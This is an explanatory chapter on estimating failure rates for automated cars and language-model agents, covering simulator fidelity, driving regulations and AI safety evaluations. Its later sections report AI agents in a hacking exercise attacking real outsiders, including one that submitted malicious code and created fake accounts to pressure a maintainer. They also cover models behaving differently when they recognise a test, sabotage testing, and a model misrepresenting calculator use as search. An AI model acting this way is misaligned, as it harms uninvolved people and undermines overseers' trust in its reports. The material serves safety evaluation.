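Most of the searches and estimates described so far ran in a simulator, so their results apply to a real car only as far as the simulated car behaves like it. Even with a correct base distribution P₀, a simulator can show a crash that the real car would have avoided, or miss one that would have happened. *Simulation fidelity* is how closely simulated results match those in real operation.

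### How simulator error affects each method

The car from the first section reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Another car cuts in, travelling 10 metres per second slower. The automated car loses 5 metres of the gap before it brakes and 8.3 metres while braking, so it crashes if the initial gap is below 13.3 metres. We assume that short gaps are rare, with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at 5 metres to its maximum at 60 metres. The table shows the results in three simulators, only one of which models the brakes correctly.

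| Simulated braking | Crashes at gaps below | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (too weak) | 15.0 m | 3.3% |
| 6 m/s² (correct) | 13.3 m | 2.3% |
| 7 m/s² (too strong) | 12.1 m | 1.7% |

An error of one-sixth in the braking makes the estimated failure probability 44% too high or 27% too low.

The effect of simulator error on a search depends on the type of failure sought. A worst-case search returns a gap of 5 metres in all three simulators, and the real car would crash there too. A search for the most likely failure returns the longest gap that still ends in a crash, because longer gaps are more common. In the simulator with weak brakes, this gap is just under 15 metres, where the real car would stop with almost 1.7 metres to spare. The most likely failure is often only just a failure, so a small simulator error is enough to change the outcome. In the simulator with strong brakes,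 the car stops in time at gaps between 12.1 and 13.3 metres, where the real car would crash, so no search in that simulator can find those crashes.

In general,

p(simulated) = p(real) − p(hidden) + p(false),

where the hidden failures happen only on the road and the false ones only in the simulator. The two errors can cancel. Suppose a car fails in 100 of every billion encounters, and the simulator hides failures worth 40 and invents others worth 40. The estimate of 100 is exactly right. But if engineers then repair everything the simulator shows them, the estimate falls to zero while the real car still fails 40 times per billion.

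A search can also make a trivial simulator fault look important. If a graphics error makes pedestrians invisible from one exact angle, the false crashes might add only 1 per billion to an estimated crash rate of 100 per billion, but a search that ignores probability could return almost nothing except those crashes. Engineers can show that such a failure is false by replaying it on a test track, but they can't replay a real failure that no simulation showed them. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider false failures potentially tolerable and missed hazards catastrophic. That view suits a search for faults, but false failures do more damage in an estimate because they can lead a regulator to reject a safe car.

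### Comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road

Zhao and colleagues propose a test called *Risk Estimation Fidelity*. It compares the failure rate estimated in simulation, p̂(sim), with the rate estimated on the road, p̂(road). The simulator passes if

P( |p̂(sim) − p̂(road)| < ε ) > 1 − α,

where ε is the tolerance and α the permitted chance of error. The difference between the two estimates has three parts: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error on the road, and the simulator's *bias*, p(sim) − p(road). More testing reduces the sampling errors, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

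In the worked example, a near miss counts as a failure. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios drawn from the distribution P₀, a rate of 3.4%. The tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

| Simulator | Runs | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the rates differ by at most 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, with more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
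| Improved | 2,000 | 58 | 2.9% | 95.1% |

The improved simulator passes with 58 near misses but would have failed with 57. The original came closer to passing after more runs mainly because its second 2,000 runs happened to include 57 near misses, compared with 45 in the first 2,000. If its rate had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited runs would have raised the confidence to only 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. For the same reason, even a simulator that matched the road perfectly would pass on its first 2,000 runs only about 40% of the time.

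A pass isn't strong evidence that a simulator is good, either. The engineers compared the improved simulator with the same 500 road scenarios they had used to find the original's errors. They could have adjusted it to match those scenarios without making it accurate on others. A fairer test would use new road scenarios.

Zhao and colleagues then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and count 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulator's near-miss rate. To apply this interval to the road, a tester has to allow for a difference of up to 2 percentage points in either direction, which widens it to between 0.7% and 5.0%. The test and the original interval each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in this wider range is about 90%. At the same confidence level, the 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower interval of 2.1% to 4.7%.

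Subtracting the measured bias doesn't help either, because it gives back the road estimate:

p̂(sim) − [p̂(sim) − p̂(road)] = p̂(road).

Zhao and colleagues accept that the test can't prove a simulator accurate. They write that testers also need evidence about the physical models and the quality of development. They leave the method for combining this evidence with test results to future work.

### When simulation adds information

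Simulation helps if the tester has other grounds to believe that the bias is small. In this example, the simulated runs narrow the range only if the limit on the bias is below about 1.2 percentage points. With a limit of half a point, the range would be 2.2% to 3.5%, less than half as wide as the interval from road data alone.

Such a limit can come from testing the parts of the simulator separately. In the braking example, suppose individual stops on a track vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second squared. Thirty stops would then measure average braking precisely enough to give the simulated failure probability a standard error of about 2%. Measuring the failure probability that precisely from real cut-ins would take more than 100,000 of them. Thirty stops are enough because we already know how braking and closing speed together produce a crash. They are not enough if the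 simulator is wrong about something else, for example if the real camera recognises the other car later than the simulated one does.

The tester can also run the same scenarios on the road and in the simulator, then use the correction that Parashar and colleagues apply to paired systems. Recreating the 500 road scenarios in the simulator and adding 50,000 further simulator runs from P₀ would narrow the 90% interval from 2.7 points to 1.6 if the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, but only to 2.3 if the correlation is 0.5. A constant simulator bias doesn't affect the estimate, because the correction uses only the difference between two simulated averages.

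Comparing overall failure rates in simulation and on the road is almost useless when failures are rare. A car that fails once in 1,000 scenarios has a 61% chance of completing 500 without a failure, so that result on the road barely distinguishes it from a car that fails once in a million. With an absolute tolerance of 2 percentage points, a simulator could pass even if its failure rate was wrong by a factor of 10,000. Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more than absolute error in real safety cases.

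### A standard for virtual test environments

On 7 October, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification that gives manufacturers and regulators a common way to qualify the virtual test environments used to evaluate automated driving systems. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the specification qualifies an environment at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it.

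The March draft from ISO (2026) covered both *open-loop* and *closed-loop* environments. In an open-loop test, the software responds to a fixed recording, whereas in a closed-loop test its actions change what happens next. An open-loop test can check whether software recognises a pedestrian, but a test of whether the car stops in time usually has to be closed-loop.

The scheme addresses the gap in Risk Estimation Fidelity because assessing how a simulator was developed provides some of the evidence that comparing failure rates does not. Assessing how it is used matters too, because a simulator may be accurate for cut-ins on dry roads but misleading on ice. Even with a qualified simulator, the tester still needs a limit on its error for the particular failures being counted before using it to support a failure probability. Highways News reports that the specification can support evidence for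 UN approval but does not replace the regulation's own requirements.

### What the regulations require

The United Nations, the European Union, China and the United States all worked on rules for automated driving in 2026. Their approaches mix statistical evidence with chosen scenarios in different ways.

| Rules | Numerical risk target | Selected difficult scenarios | Comparison with a competent driver | Monitoring in service |
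|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | No single figure | Critical situations and system failures | Required | Required |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Indicative only: 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Required, some with exact limits | One input to the maker's criteria | Required |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Unclear | Conformity tests | Unclear | Unclear |
| US rulemaking | Undecided | Planned | Undecided | Crash reporting exists; new metrics planned |

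**United Nations.** The two UN texts are closely related. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while countries outside that system can write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law. The UN's vehicle forum backed both in June 2026, but No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of them do.

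UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, prove that their virtual testing tools are credible, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft global regulation relies on a safety case rather than a single performance figure.

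The competent driver is a loosely defined standard. Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) calls it a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, without presuming that any approach is better. A British proposal from May, listed in the same document, mentions two possibilities: models of a reference driver and standards of behaviour. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, three reference drivers avoided between 80% and 97% of the same collisions. Two manufacturers could both claim to match a competent driver while meeting quite different standards, unless the approval authority compares their definitions.

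**European Union.** A footnote in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* suggests that a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing a system to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable, which the regulation defines as no higher than with manual driving in comparable services and situations. They must set acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, taking into account any available data on accidents and on competent, careful drivers.

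At 25 mph, the indicative rate is equivalent to 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for American drivers. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating it directly would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. Since 2022, the EU has admitted driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme that allows 1,500 registrations of each type a year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The rate is useful as a target for a safety case, but no manufacturer can prove it by road testing before approval.

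The regulation is more exact about scenarios. If a vehicle cuts in, the automated one has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking, ρ the delay before braking starts, and τ the time it takes to reach full force. For vehicles whose passengers are seated and belted, the values are 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

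With a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 metres. The car in the example crashes at any gap below 13.3 metres, so it would break the rule at gaps between 10.8 and 13.3 metres. A human who takes 0.75 seconds to react and brakes equally hard would need nearly 16 metres to avoid a crash. So for cut-ins, the EU demands more than the competent-driver model in the UN's lane-keeping rules can achieve. A manufacturer may use other values, but must document them and support them with data from vehicles in service.

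Other rules cover people crossing the road. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle has to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian walking at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist riding at up to 15 km/h. If something hides them from view, the vehicle only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. Manufacturers also have to generate scenarios from data and expert knowledge, without limiting them to recorded values. This makes them less likely to test a system only against the hazards in existing databases.

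*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment by the European Commission, adds requirements for automated parking so that manufacturers can sell such systems in unlimited numbers. A car that is parking itself may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone who cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. A car can come close to meeting this requirement in a car park, where it can slow down enough, but no car could meet it in most traffic. With the EU's braking values, a car can stop within 3 metres only from below about 17 km/h, so it would have to stay below that speed wherever a child could step out 3 metres ahead.

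GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for systems that drive by themselves, with or without a person ready to take over. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* gives its publication date as 30 July 2026 and its start date as 1 July 2027. TechNode lists its subjects as driving tasks, the user interface, notices to users, safety assurance and remote assistance, and doesn't mention a numerical risk target. IGARR's *China* (2026), a notice from March, describes a safety case assessment together with conformity tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detail. The Chinese standard may therefore have kept the draft's competent-driver requirement.

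The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has not yet proposed its rules for automated vehicles. Before it does, it plans to ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" these vehicles need and how to test them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that manufacturers should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need tests with a clear result more than European manufacturers do. Morrison wants to finish the rules before the end of President Trump's term.

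Claims Journal links the effort to recent failures in ordinary situations. Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, despite the company's low overall rate of injury crashes. A test with a stationary school bus would directly check how cars respond to school buses, though manufacturers may tune their cars to pass a published set of tests.

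NHTSA has also asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years, in a shorter form. These reports supplied the crash data for the insurers' study of Waymo, so they are useful even without a new performance standard. The United States could adopt parts of the global regulation, although NHTSA notes that a country may decide it cannot write the text into its law.

### Is the public part of the experiment?

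Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's rules allow automated vehicles to be approved without first resolving the uncertainty about them. The rules limit where the vehicles may drive, require tests of how the whole system behaves in chosen scenarios, and leave much of the remaining assessment to road tests and surveillance after sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

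His description is largely right. But requiring 30 million hours without a death before approval would not end the experiment, because the vehicles would have to drive those hours on public roads as well. A safety driver would reduce the danger, but would also make it harder to tell what the system would have done alone.

The argument for the regulators' approach is that different kinds of evidence make up for one another's weaknesses. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's analysis, stresses that no single validation method is sufficient. Simulation can cover rare events, track tests check the simulator, and monitoring can reveal hazards that both missed. This is a good argument for using all three, but it doesn't settle how much risk the public should bear during monitoring.

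Limiting fleet size is one way to reduce the deaths a dangerous design causes before investigators find the fault. If a design causes 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, ten times the indicative rate, and 1,500 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, the first death would come after about ten weeks on average. If investigators then took three months to find the cause and the fleet kept driving, 1.4 more people would be expected to die. With 150 vehicles, the first death would come after almost two years on average, and 0.14 further deaths would be expected during the investigation. Authorities can also act before anyone dies. Among human drivers, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a rise in injuries should usually show up much sooner than a death, unless the design's failures are unusually deadly.

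## Systems that face attackers, and language-model agents

Attackers look for a system's weaknesses, whereas rain is no more likely to fall on a car whose cameras handle it badly. Someone who discovers that a certain sticker makes a car misread stop signs can put it on every stop sign in town. A scenario with almost no probability under the base distribution P₀ then becomes common because the car fails in it.

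When a system faces attackers, the distribution of scenarios depends on the system itself and changes after each repair. Suppose attackers can break a system by method A, which takes 100 attempts on average, or by method B, which takes 200, so they all use A. If the flaw that A exploits is repaired, they will switch to B, so the repair only doubles the average number of attempts they need. The same repair would have prevented all of A's failures if they had been accidents.

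### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 50,000 have a 99% chance. After one success, the attacker can often repeat the method or publish it.

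The 63% depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose one in every 100 prompts (written requests) to a language model has a 1% chance of producing a forbidden answer each time it is sent, and the others never produce one. The average chance per attempt is again 1 in 10,000. An attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 10,000 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding, while one who picks a new prompt at random each time has a 63% chance. An attacker who can tell which prompts came close will do better than either.

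### When to plan for the worst case

Worst-case search is a better guide than weighting scenarios by probability when attempts take almost no effort or money and one success is enough to cause serious harm. Testers should then assume that attackers will find any weakness that a good search can find, however rarely it would come up by accident.

But most attackers have limited skill, time and money, so making success less likely helps against them. In the table's invented example, a repair cuts the chance of success per attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

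| Attackers | Attempts each | Expected number who succeed before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 casual | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 persistent | 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 with vast resources | 10 million | 1 | 1 |

The repair stops nearly all the casual attackers and most of the persistent ones, but makes no difference to the last. If each attempt costs ten cents, the repair also raises the average cost of a success from $1,000 to $100,000, which is more than many attacks are worth. A company can also reduce the number of attempts, for example by blocking accounts that send many suspicious requests. To decide whether these measures are enough, it has to estimate how many attackers there are and how hard they will try, so it still needs probabilities.

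### Sampling real use

Most people who use a language model aren't attacking it, and the company that runs it has records of what they ask. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described using these records for tests, which they called *production evaluations*. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported a larger study, based on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off conversations after a user message, had a new model write the next response, and used another model to check that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is a plain Monte Carlo estimate, with recent use as P₀.

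After each release, the researchers could compare the estimates with the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

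Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor gave forecasts as good overall as the simulation's, because many of the rates hardly changed. The simulation was more useful when they did change. Williams and colleagues also compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This collection resembles the results of a search because it contains known failures regardless of how common they are. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change for 12 and the challenging prompts for 7. The challenging prompts on extremism produced no bad responses from any of the models, yet the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

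To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from sampling error. The difference between the replayed and real rates explained most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Poor simulation fidelity therefore caused more error than changes in what users asked.

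A sample of real use can't reveal failures rarer than some limit, which OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model answers a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages will happen about 100 times a day, but a simulation of a million responses has about a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling.

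### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For models that always output the token with the highest probability, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a randomly generated prompt would produce one particular rare token.

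They compared importance sampling with extrapolation, which uses the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts to calculate how often that activity would become extreme enough to produce the token. On two small models, the two importance-sampling methods had average error scores between 2.2 and 3.3, where lower is better. The better extrapolation method scored 3.8 on one model and 4.9 on the other, and giving every token the same probability scored 6.5 and 6.9. Neither importance-sampling method was best for every type of prompt.

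*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no prompt that produces them and returns an estimate of zero. This is the same problem as overlooking a failure region. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because extreme internal activity doesn't follow the simple distributions it assumes. The paper's own method works level by level, like multilevel splitting.

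### Forecasting from a small test

Companies care about broader behaviour than a single token, such as whether any of 100,000 prompts will obtain instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from tests of a few hundred prompts. They start from the *elicitation probability* of each prompt x, written p(x), which is the chance that the model's response to x shows the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million. If users send n prompts once each, the chance of at least one bad response is

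1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)).

Measuring tiny elicitation probabilities by sampling would take millions of responses per prompt. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the probability the model gives each of its tokens. This calculation is fast and produces a graded score even when every sampled response is safe, but it leaves out harmful answers that are worded differently.

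The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability into a score, −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises with p(x).
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates their scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in real use, such as 1 in 100,000.

Extreme-value theory predicts such a line for many distributions, if the scores are high enough. In terms of Q(n), the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, the line means that

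−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ,

where C and k are constants that come from the fit. In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows and the formula gives the rest.

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they reach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 |

None of the 1,000 prompts looks dangerous by itself, but 100,000 prompts will probably include one that works about once in 60 attempts.

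Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts was too low 72% of the time. The new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

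The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use, so Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal soon sends prompts unlike those in the test, and the forecast is then based on the wrong distribution.

### Red-teaming and automated audits

In *red-teaming*, testers play an attacker who adapts, changing their approach until the model misbehaves. In an automated audit, another model generates the situations and simulates the users and tools. Both are forms of falsification, so the share of attempts that succeed doesn't show how often the model will misbehave in use.

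Red-teaming can also find failures that don't involve an attacker, such as an AI agent sabotaging work its users have given it. When tests find no sabotage, the result is hard to interpret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute says this isn't enough to conclude that models never will, because it tested few scenarios and the models may have realised they were being tested. In an earlier project, it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might miss such behaviour.

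Testers can make a search more relevant by basing it on failures from real use. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks and built adversarial tests from the failures. It found that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. However, such tests measure progress only on known failures.

### Replaying a test incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about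 11% to 35%. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. They replayed the run without internet access, using another model to simulate responses from websites and tools. Each replay began just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, with a summary of its work so far. They added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and ran each version 25 times.

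Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is at least 89%, with 95% confidence. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, provided the summary contained about four or more clarifications. Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 runs in 25. Chance can't explain a drop that large, but with only 25 runs, the remaining rate could be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

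These are conditional probabilities, like the later factors in multilevel splitting. They measure how often a model continues an attack already under way, not how often it starts one. To measure how often models start attacks, the researchers used 100 new simulated hacking exercises in which the model's earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

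| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 rarely got this far, but all three often continued an attack when a replay started them in the middle of it. A model that rarely starts an attack may therefore still be dangerous if it takes over another agent's half-finished work.

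The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. For Opus 5.5, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1% for 300 runs, but those runs were 100 exercises repeated three times each. If the model tends to do the same thing each time it repeats an exercise, there were effectively only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%.

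The 60% is also not a failure rate for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the exercises around a failure they already knew about. Anthropic's incidents show how much such a rate depends on which runs the tester counts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which the company believed the model could have had internet access found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems, or 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth case, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The lower rate isn't evidence of greater safety, because the wider search included many runs in which the model had no opportunity to break into anything.

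### What carries over poorly from vehicles

A carmaker can limit a car to dry motorways and list most of what happens there. But people use a language model for almost anything, so nobody can divide its work into a complete set of logical scenarios. People also give harder and longer tasks to a more capable model, so P₀ depends on the system even when nobody is attacking it. Williams and colleagues warn that past conversations may not represent how people will use a much more capable model.

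Simulating an agent's surroundings is also harder, because a single run can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and websites. Williams and colleagues used one language model to imitate the results of these commands, and asked another to tell a real run from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the imitating model the original run, the code the user had been working on, past command results and read-only access to online services.

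Language models can also recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test runs and always behaves well in those. Then only about 30 of 300 runs without a failure show how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on the failure probability there is about 10% instead of 1%. Testers can't easily make this correction, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

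This may partly explain why later Anthropic models did so much better than Mythos 5. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and it came up much more often in the later models' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Recognizing a test can also bias a result the other way, because a model may attack more readily if it concludes that nothing is real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated, so its 32% may be too high.

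Tests made from real conversations largely avoid this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, against 99% to 100% of runs from conventional tests. But ordinary conversations rarely include situations where a serious failure could happen, and the situations testers construct to fill this gap are the easiest to recognise. Searching for rare failures therefore makes it harder to keep a test realistic.

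Finally, all copies of a model can fail together. Suppose a million copies are running and each has a 1 in a million chance of failing today. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, and ten or more are extremely unlikely. If they all depend on the same trigger, such as a web page that every copy reads, there is a 1 in a million chance that all million copies fail at once. The average number of failures is one in both cases. Cars that share software have this problem too, but each car meets different traffic, and nobody can easily put the same obstacle in front of all of them. An attacker who controls the web page can cause the shared failure deliberately, and the 1 in a million estimate then no longer applies.

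A large sample is also less informative when its conversations share the same conditions. A million conversations from one week cover only that week's news, software settings and popular tricks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the weeks a model was in use than between models, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Testers should therefore sample many separate weeks, and treat a bound calculated from the number of conversations as too optimistic.
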